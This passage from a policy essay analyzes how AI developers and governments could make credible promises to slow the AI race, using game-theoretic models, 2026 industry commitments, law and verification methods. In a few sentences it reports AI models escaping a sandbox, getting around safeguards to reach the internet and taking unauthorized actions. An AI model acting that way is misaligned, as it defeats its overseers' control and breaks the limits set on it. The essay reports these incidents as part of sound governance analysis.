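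But the sender keeps the assets, so it could disconnect the switch or build new systems without one. The expense of replacing a large part of its forces would itself be some deterrent. The mechanism could also disable the existing systems if the sender built unrestricted ones. But someone would have to detect the new systems, and the mechanism would have to keep working through many generations of technology.

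False alarms are more dangerous here than with an ordinary deposit, because the assets at stake may protect the country. Suppose the mechanism would destroy assets worth 500 and has a 1 percent chance each year of going off by mistake. An honest sender would lose 5 a year on average and have almost a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm over ten years.

A rival that could forge evidence of an American first strike might also set the mechanism off deliberately, to disable American forces before attacking them. A mechanism meant to prevent a preventive war could then make one easier to win, and sabotage would become more tempting as the United States staked more on its promise. An American government that wanted to cheat would instead try to hide its strike from the sensors.

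Whether it is easier to fake a signal or to suppress a real one depends on the design. Patell and Guest suggest that forging a properly authenticated message may be harder than jamming one. With physical sensors, such as radar or seismometers, faking a sign of an attack may be easier than hiding every sign of a real one.

An emergency override would limit the damage from a false alarm, but a government with a decisive lead might use it to escape the penalty. A temporary lock that shut down the data centers for a month instead of destroying them would also reduce the harm from a mistake, but it would weaken the punishment for a real first strike.

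### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

Patell and Guest point to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a partial precedent. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. Any participant could notify the council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. This procedure, known as snapback, reversed the usual effect of the veto. Russia or China could normally have vetoed sanctions, but to stop these from returning they needed a resolution that the Western permanent members could veto.

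On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. A resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September, with four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Russia and China also failed to win a six-month delay (Nichols 2025, *United Nations arms embargo, other sanctions reimposed on Iran*). The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time, despite the objections of these two permanent members of the Security Council.

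So the procedure worked as designed, but it was used very late. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, and by September 2025 it held 48 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025). The threat of snapback had not stopped Iran. It had not reassured Iran's enemies either, since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, more than two months before anyone began the snapback process.

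The delay arose because the procedure was not fully automatic. The three European governments had to decide to trigger it, and for years they tried to bring Iran back into the deal instead. They could use the threat only once, which gave them a reason to save it. They acted when their right to do so was about to expire in October, a deadline noted in the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. Once the sanctions had returned, Iran had less to lose, and it said it would suspend a new arrangement with international inspectors (Davenport 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

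Iran's incentive to comply had also shrunk before it broke the limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while Iran was still complying. China's representative told the council that this had deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits and left it no choice but to comply less. That view was partisan, but it fits the logic of a reducible cost. If compliance was originally worth 100 to Iran and the American sanctions took away 60, snapback could take away only the remaining 40.

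Iran disputed the snapback penalty even though nobody could veto it. It argued that the three governments had lost the right to use snapback by effectively abandoning the deal themselves, and that they had skipped the deal's procedure for resolving disputes, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. The British representative replied that the rules required only a participant's notification. The UN restored the sanctions, but individual states have to enforce them. China, which had voted to keep them lifted, is one of Iran's largest trading partners, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's 'economic D-Day' threats become warnings for countries to sever financial ties* (2026) notes.

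Snapback gave diplomats 30 days to correct a mistake or reach a settlement. That was reasonable for a uranium stockpile that had grown over six years, but an AI-enabled first strike might be over before a council could meet. A penalty for such an attack would have to take effect within minutes or hours, leaving little time to check whether the alarm is real.

### Removing the option

All these penalties have to be larger than the sender's gain from breaking its promise, and nobody knows how large that gain is. A foreclosure guarantee doesn't require knowing it, because the guarantee removes the option of breaking the promise. An aggressive government then cannot exploit its lead, however much it would gain from doing so.

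Patell and Guest's main example is the *active shield*, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. An active shield is a weapon with built-in limits that prevent or restrict its use for attack. In the strictest version, it could fire only after its own sensors had detected that an enemy had struck first.

Even imperfect limits could persuade B to wait. In the earlier example, B thought there was a 40 percent chance that A was aggressive, and B would lose 100 if A exploited its lead and 20 if B attacked first. If an aggressive A had a chance x of getting around the limits, B's expected loss from waiting would be 0.4 × x × 100. B would wait as long as x was no more than 50 percent. But if B stood to lose 400, because its survival was at stake, it would wait only if x was no more than 12.5 percent.

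Nuclear weapons already have a simpler kind of lock, the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from firing them without authorization. This shows that a government can put effective limits on its own weapons. But these locks only restrain individuals, since the government can still authorize the weapons' use. An active shield would have to restrain the government itself.

Rivals would therefore need to know that the weapons had these limits, that nobody could remove them, and that the United States wasn't building other weapons without them. Active shields would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, because a few would reassure nobody if the United States could attack with everything else it had. Rivals would need to know less about a deposit, only that the assets exist and that the United States would lose them.

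Either side could also try to deceive the sensors. An American government that wanted to strike first could try to make them register a false attack, and a rival could try to hide a real one so that the weapons stayed locked. Patell and Guest point out that this could spoil the negotiations too, because each side would argue for conditions that it privately knew how to fake.

Limits on the AI systems themselves raise a different problem, because dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress. Developers would have to find and suppress these abilities, not merely avoid adding them. A guarantee strict enough to keep a model's general research from leading to weapons could also prevent much useful science.

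Simpler restrictions on weapons would be easier to agree on and harder to fool. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American long-range nuclear missile, that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. It would only have to determine where it was, not who had started a war. But the United States could not use such a missile to retaliate against that rival. As long as it relied on the threat of retaliation, it would have to leave some of its most powerful weapons unrestricted, including some of those its rivals have most reason to fear.

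## Promises to slow down between AI developers

An AI company may want its rivals to believe that it will slow down, so that they feel able to slow down too. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster rival, but it may also avoid an accident that would ruin both. If that danger is large enough, companies will slow down for their own sake, even without a penalty for breaking their promises.

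### When a promise is needed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how large the danger has to be. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, which stands for things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

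Each firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. A firm that slows from full speed to the speed of safety therefore loses (1 − g)α of profit growth if it slows alone. If its rival slows too, it gets (1 − g)β of that growth back. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when two level firms advance together at the speed of safety, and they find that the outcome depends on the yearly risk of disaster:

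- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

If the risk grows with the leader's distance from safety, they use the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.

Suppose racing adds 40 percentage points a year to a firm's own profit growth and takes 20 points from its rival's, and safety advances at half of full speed. A firm that slows down alone then loses 20 points of growth a year, and if both slow down, each loses 10. Both firms start level with safety and discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and the risk is constant above the safety level. The table gives each firm's value in multiples of its current yearly profit.

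| Yearly risk of disaster | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 percent** | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| **15 percent** | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| **25 percent** | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing |

At a risk of 5 percent, a firm that races gets a payoff of at least 6.7 whatever its rival does, so neither firm can believe the other's promise to slow down unless something backs it up.

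At 15 percent, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. One firm can't solve this problem by slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead considers keeping to the speed of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival never slows down, doing so leaves the leader about 1.5 percent worse off than racing at once, so it races.

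At 25 percent, a firm in the lead gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does, because avoiding the risk is worth more to it than the 20 points of growth. But a leader far above the safety level may still keep racing, because its existing models would remain dangerous during a pause and safety might take too long to catch up.

The model leaves out penalties for racing, but one is easy to add. Suppose a firm that has promised to pace loses a fixed share of its value for every year it races. To a firm that cares only about expected profits, losing 5 percent of its value a year is as bad as a 5 percent yearly risk of losing everything, so the penalty can be added to the risk.

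In the 5 percent case, a penalty of 5 percent a year is enough to make pacing stable, but ruling out racing takes more than 15 percent. Neither firm would volunteer for such a penalty, because both are worth more if they race. A government might still impose one, because it would also count the harm a disaster does to everybody else, while the firms in the model care only that a disaster would end their profits.

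If the risk is 15 percent, a penalty of just over 5 percent rules out racing and leaves only the outcome that both firms prefer. Firms in this position have a selfish reason to ask for a penalty on themselves, as long as it also applies to their rivals. If the risk is 25 percent and both firms know it, a penalty adds nothing. It would still help if they wrongly believed the risk was 15 percent.

In the middle range, two firms can penalize each other for racing without an outside enforcer. Each paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either has raced. This threat works like a tied-hands cost imposed by the rival, but hidden progress weakens it by delaying the rival's response.

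Faster progress on safety also helps. In the example, if safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would fall from 10 and 20 percent to 5 and 10 percent, and a 15 percent risk would make racing unstable.

### Punishing only those who promised

In the middle and upper ranges of this model, fear of disaster can keep firms to a slower pace without any sanction. Punishment plays a larger role in an earlier model by Han and colleagues. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development* (2021) describes developers that can either work safely or take shortcuts, which make them faster but may end in disaster. These developers tend to copy whichever approach has been earning more, rather than calculate what their rivals will do.

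Han and colleagues found that punishing everyone who takes risks can leave society worse off, because some risks are worth taking. They got better results by letting developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to work safely, and punishing only those that signed and then broke it. Either the other developers or an institution could carry out the punishment. A developer that plans to take shortcuts then has little reason to sign, so signing is evidence that a developer intends to work safely.

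This arrangement is close to tying hands, but the promises that AI companies have actually made mostly lack such a penalty.

### An early signal from Anthropic

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* includes a case study of Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had Claude working in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off a rush among other companies. CSET treated the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and the delay as a sign that the company did not want to speed up the race.

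Anthropic's delay did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT. It was also weak evidence of what Anthropic would do once it had caught up, and by 2026 Anthropic was at the forefront of development.

In June 2026 the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, should set the rules.

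Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorized actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). These pauses are weak evidence of either company's willingness to hold back, because even the most aggressive developer has reason to stop and fix a model it can't control.

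### The promises of September and November 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

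*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) followed on 30 November. It proposed legislation and announced further steps by Anthropic. The table sorts the four main measures by type of cost.

| Measure | What Anthropic gives up | Main kind of cost | Does it penalize speeding up later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | Some of its secrecy | Tied hands, with a smaller installment cost | Yes, if they publish and somebody reacts |
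| **Delay in pretraining** | At least six weeks | Sunk cost | No |
| **Pause in general releases** | Sales of new models | Installment cost while it lasts | No |
| **14-day wait** | Two weeks of use for each new frontier model | Installment cost, with weakly tied hands | A little |

The evaluators get ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic gives them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that METR, SecureBio and Accenture had people inside the company by late November.

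Evaluators make it riskier for Anthropic to break its other promises, because they can tell the public about a breach. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to a government, and a bank can't remove them. Until a law requires evaluators, an AI company can end the arrangement, though the evaluators' departure would itself be a warning.

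Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic postponed this stage of its next model until at least January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of restraint than the summer's pauses. He also called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

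But the delay is a sunk cost. Anthropic can't get those weeks back by staying slow, and it won't lose anything extra by speeding up in January.

It isn't clear that the delay cost Anthropic much overall. The company had gone public earlier that month, and its shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Other news may have contributed, including weekend rumors of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. But if investors were rewarding the delay, a company with no interest in restraint could have profited from the same announcement. By Spence's reasoning, observers then couldn't use the announcement to distinguish such a company from one that wanted restraint.

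The pause in general releases has a similar weakness. Anthropic said it would hold back new frontier models until it had improved its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. Every week without a new model costs it sales. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason not to release a product that criminals can easily abuse, and it decides for itself when the classifiers are good enough. In October, Amodei had pointed to an earlier delay of this kind, saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*).

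The 14-day wait comes closest to a rule about the race itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait that long before using it for research on making later models more capable. The delay recurs with every such model. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so it could drop the rule without clearly breaking its word. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, several times longer than the one his company adopted.

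Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to working on safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. This reassignment may be a better signal than the delay, because reversing it would disrupt many people's work again. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it could also speed up safety, which makes pacing easier to sustain even if nobody believes the promise.

Amodei did not promise to slow down unconditionally. He called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Johnson took him to mean that Anthropic would not let its competitors overtake it, and that he hoped the delay would push them to support a wider halt.

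### How rivals responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within about a day of the September essay that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement on pacing that asked for something similar.

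Such quick agreement is what the model predicts in the middle range of risk, where each firm is happy to slow down if the others do. But companies that meant to keep racing could have said the same, since agreeing in public costs almost nothing. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman did acknowledge that shifting OpenAI's attention to safety would have a cost.

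Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It favors continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposes that these limits evolve and that companies have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, read this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A promise this open is hard to break and therefore hard to enforce. A fixed threshold would be clearer but could become outdated within months.

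By then OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it did so in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards to reach the internet. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals for a common rule that the industry had discussed. It predicts that getting every frontier developer to accept one of them will be even harder than pacing itself.

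Competition law is another obstacle. If rival companies agree to hold back their products, regulators may treat the agreement as a cartel. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety without breaking the law. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its newer protection for standards that competitors set together covers only sustainability, as Constantin points out. Companies can partly avoid this problem by making unilateral promises, or matching ones in public, but these leave the terms vague, and each company interprets its own.

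### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay in the November measures would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues while the big training run is delayed.

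A waiting period does more because it applies to every new frontier model. Research can continue during the wait, but only with older models. The table compares the measures.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| **Six-week delay in pretraining** | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| **14-day wait, kept up throughout** | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
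| **60- to 90-day wait** | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |
| **15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research** | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

The estimate for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) and assumes that the cap starts in January 2027. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It also used the AI Futures Project's model, so its result is not independent support for the other figures. All of these estimates depend on how quickly AI will come to speed up its own development, which is very uncertain.

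Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, none of Anthropic's own measures would add nearly that much time.

A delay can cost a company a lot of business and still do little for safety. If Anthropic releases its next model six weeks late, customers may move to a rival even though dangerous capabilities arrive only days later. The lost business could make the delay a convincing signal. But rivals deciding whether they can slow down too will also look at how long the company has held back dangerous capabilities, which may be only a few days.

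Lifland wants a much larger signal, aimed at China. He argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would be a sunk cost, while the threat to resume would give China a reason to cooperate. Amodei's objection applies, since the United States would lose some of its lead if China used the pause to catch up. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so restraint by American companies alone probably can't be enough.

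### Safety frameworks and their exits

Companies had been making written promises of restraint for three years before Amodei's essays. In September 2023, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which it promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safety measures could handle. OpenAI followed in December with a *Preparedness Framework*, in which it promised not to release models above a certain level of risk.

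The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Later exceptions were broader. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the American government to act. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its own policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival.

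In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, even if its rivals did not, whenever its safeguards were not ready. The new policy separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it led the race and its leaders saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Seven months later, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

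These exits weaken the promises but may also make them easier to believe. A company would probably break a promise that it expected to ruin it, so few rivals would have trusted an unconditional one. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms also speed up when a rival does, and the prospect of this response helps deter the rival from speeding up.

The strength of these promises depends on how easily a company can use the exit. In the model, both firms eventually see each other's progress and agree on what counts as a breach. Under the frameworks, each company judges for itself whether a rival has become dangerous, and it may be tempted to see danger when it wants to speed up. If several companies have such clauses, one reckless developer could also release them all from their promises. OpenAI's condition that it must confirm the change and announce it publicly helps, because a false claim would be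 easier to expose. It would be better still if an outside body decided whether the exit condition had been met.

Amodei defends staying at the front of the field as a way to spread good practices, because other companies copy them to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company that races in order to set an example also encourages others to race. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and occasionally has the choice made for it by outside pressure. A rival would find it hard to infer the company's motives from such a mixed record.

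### When the law penalizes a broken promise

AI developers can now be fined for breaking some of their published promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars for each violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. The attorney general there can sue over missing reports and false statements. The main requirements of both laws apply to companies with at least 500 million dollars in annual revenue, as Lawfare notes.

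SB 53 thus ties a company's hands with terms the company writes itself. If its framework says it will delay a model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing the model early could cost the company money and embarrass it. This resembles the agreement in Han and colleagues' model, except that the company must publish a framework and can choose only its contents.

A company can still escape its promises by changing its framework, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It could also write a framework that promises very little or has many exceptions. Because the law penalizes companies for breaking their promises, it gives them a reason to promise less. Amodei's 14-day wait, announced in an essay, is not automatically part of Anthropic's framework, and the company would take on more risk by adding it.

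The fines are also small compared with what a company could gain by breaking its promise. For a company with 500 million dollars in annual revenue, the smallest these rules cover, a fine of 1 million dollars is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If releasing a model six weeks early, against its promise, raised that company's revenue over the following year by just 1 percent, it would gain 5 million dollars. With an even chance of escaping punishment, its expected fine would be at most half a million dollars, a tenth of the gain.

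In the earlier example, ruling out racing at the middle level of risk took a penalty of just over 5 percent of a firm's value per year. That would be more than 25 million dollars even if the company were worth only one year's revenue. A court might count each day of a six-week breach as a separate violation, which would raise California's maximum fine to 42 million dollars. That would still be a minor expense for the leading developers, whose revenue is many times the threshold.

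The fines may do more good by establishing publicly that a company broke its word. An official finding could influence customers, employees and lawmakers, and it makes what the company promised harder to dispute. Evaluators inside the company make such a finding more likely.

Consumer protection law can impose larger penalties. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, including misleading claims that matter to consumers' choices. The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first offense, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012, Facebook accepted such an order to settle charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, about 9 percent of its revenue in the previous year.

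A penalty of that size could influence even the richest AI companies, but enforcement is slow. Facebook paid seven years after the order, and dangerous AI capabilities could arrive much sooner. A promise to rivals also fits the law less well than a promise about privacy. Regulators would have to show that people chose a chatbot partly because its developer had said it would train its next model slowly. If a company said only that it "intends" or "plans" to wait, and meant it at the time, the statement would be even harder to treat as deceptive.

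Ordinary liability for harm could cost a company more than any of these fines. Amodei argues that new regulation should preserve this liability, so that companies remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey every safety law. A court might treat a broken safety promise as evidence of such a failure. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but doubts that it is enough, because the incentives are misaligned. Victims can sue only after the harm is done, and a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. If a disaster ended both firms' profits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, victims would have no company left to sue.

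Amodei's proposed legislation would go beyond fines by letting the government block a commercial release, and even training or deployment inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He prefers this to limiting the computing power that companies may use for research, because a blocked company could earn permission to continue by making its technology safer. Like a foreclosure guarantee, a power to block models would work however much a company stood to gain from racing. But the government would still have to judge which models were too dangerous. Lifland expects people to contest those judgments because the science of measuring AI risk is immature. He still supports the power because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own work.

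## Detecting a broken promise

A government can block a dangerous model only if it knows the model exists. Political penalties and deposits also depend on somebody noticing the breach early, because a sender that has secretly gained a decisive lead may no longer care about the penalty.

### What an observer would have to see

What counts as evidence depends on the promise.

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Main difficulty |
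|---|---|---|
| **To develop more slowly** | More training, or more capable internal models, than the sender declared | Progress can stay hidden until release |
| **To build no undeclared systems** | Chips or data centers missing from the sender's declarations | Inspectors don't know where to look |
| **To keep models within certain limits** | Tests of the models actually in use | The sender may be running an altered copy |
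| **Not to use a lead against rivals** | An attack, or plans for one | Clear evidence may come too late |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to check both that the declared uses of computing power are accurately described and follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. Testing a company's public chatbot isn't enough, because it would not reveal a model that the company uses only for its own research, and a dishonest developer might recognize the tests and fake the answers.

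Some promises need less checking than others. If a country promises to own no more than a certain amount of computing power, inspectors have to count its chips but don't need to know what the chips are doing. If it promises to train models more slowly, inspectors need to know both how many chips it has and what they are doing.

A promise not to use a lead is the hardest to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) leaves out agreements that are only about intentions, because nobody can observe an intention. Even an attack may not reveal who broke the promise, since the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell who was behind it.

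A rival could inspect the sender's weapons instead, but governments rarely allow rivals a close look. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today, and still limited after five years of serious effort. This is a problem for the active shield, because rivals would have to confirm its built-in limits.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

Finding a secret data center proves a breach, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule one out, because inspectors may have looked in the wrong places. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the sender has a hidden project, and that a search would find such a project half the time. If a search finds nothing, the chance falls to 25 percent, then to 14 percent after a second empty search and 8 percent after a third.

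In the earlier model, B would attack if it saw more than a 20 percent chance that A would exploit its lead. If a hidden project meant that A would exploit its lead, B would need two searches that found nothing before it was willing to wait. But the second search helps only if it could find something that the first one missed. If the project is underground and both searches rely on satellite photographs, the chance that it exists stays at 25 percent, where the first search left it.

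A country could also put a data center under water, disguise it as something else or spread its chips over many small sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements to tracking each chip from the factory to its destruction, though inspectors would also have to locate the chips already sold. Hiding a data center also takes builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

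A cheater will choose whichever method is least likely to get it caught. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations at declared data centers but only 30 percent at hidden ones, it will build a hidden one. A deposit therefore has to be large enough to deter a sender that faces only a 30 percent chance of losing it.

Inspectors also need to know how small a project to look for. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which leaves ordinary computing alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much stricter limit. Outside a monitored site, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their agreement would also prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations,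 about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. A low limit makes a secret project harder to hide but brings many more companies and universities under inspection.

Even a strict limit on chips would weaken over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms. This research is harder to police than chips, because an algorithm takes up almost no space and satellites can't photograph it. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest capabilities while governments prepare defenses.

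### Why delay helps a cheater

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, each firm sees at once when its rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which progress stays hidden for a fixed time, L, until the firm deploys its new model. If one firm races while the other keeps to the speed of safety, g, the cheater will be ahead by

L(1 − g)

when its rival finds out. The rival then starts racing too, but it can't go faster than full speed, so it never catches up. If safety advances at half of full speed and progress stays hidden for a year, the cheater keeps a lead worth six months of racing.

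The delay matters only in the middle range of risk, where each firm holds back because it expects its rival to retaliate.

In the earlier numerical example, that range ran from a 10 to a 20 percent yearly risk of disaster, and pacing was worth 5 times a firm's current yearly profit. At a risk of 15 percent, the corresponding value of cheating is

6.67 − 2.67e^(−0.15L)

with L in years. If the rival notices immediately, cheating is worth only 4. It becomes worth more than 5, and pacing breaks down, once progress can stay hidden for more than about three years.

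| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay at which pacing still holds |
|---|---|
| **11 percent** | About 6 months |
| **12 percent** | About 13 months |
| **15 percent** | About 3 years |
| **18 percent** | About 7 years |

These times depend on the profit figures in the example, but they show that firms with only a weak reason to slow down need to see each other's progress quickly. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Outside evaluators like those now working inside Anthropic could shorten the delay before rivals learn of that progress.

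Slow detection also weakens a deposit. If secret racing is worth 5 a month to a company, a deposit of 30 deters it only if it expects to be caught within six months. Similarly, how often nuclear inspectors need to inspect a country depends on its "break-out time", roughly how long it would take to build a weapon. The equivalent for AI is harder to estimate, particularly if AI speeds up its own development.

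### What inspectors can check now

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on what happens inside data centers. They thought such verification would be possible after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Baker and colleagues describe six verification methods that could eventually work largely independently of one another.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
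|---|---|---|
| **Whistleblower programs** | Could start with little preparation | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| **Interviews with staff** | Could start with little preparation | Staff may lie convincingly |
| **National intelligence** | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |
| **Devices that record data passing between chips** | Simple versions perhaps within months | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
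| **Sensors that measure power use and similar signs** | Could be added to existing chips, but need more research | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
| **Security features inside chips** | Some exist, while new ones would take several years | Hackers have often broken such features |

The methods that rely on people are the most practical today. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254. A secret is hard to keep among that many people. But as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will know enough to report a breach.

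Features inside the chips could show most precisely what a developer had done, if inspectors could trust those features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection on an Intel security component with a high security certification. A similar flaw in AI chips might be impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy them in as little as several months of focused work, though they leave open how long a large-scale rollout would take. Baker and colleagues point out that precise checks might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

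More recent proposals still depend on tools that don't exist. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring for them. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by tomsmilton, quotes the July 2026 statement in which employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The article also includes Amodei's assumption that building the most powerful systems could take only one or two years. If Amodei is right, the first promises of restraint will have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

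### When inspection reveals too much

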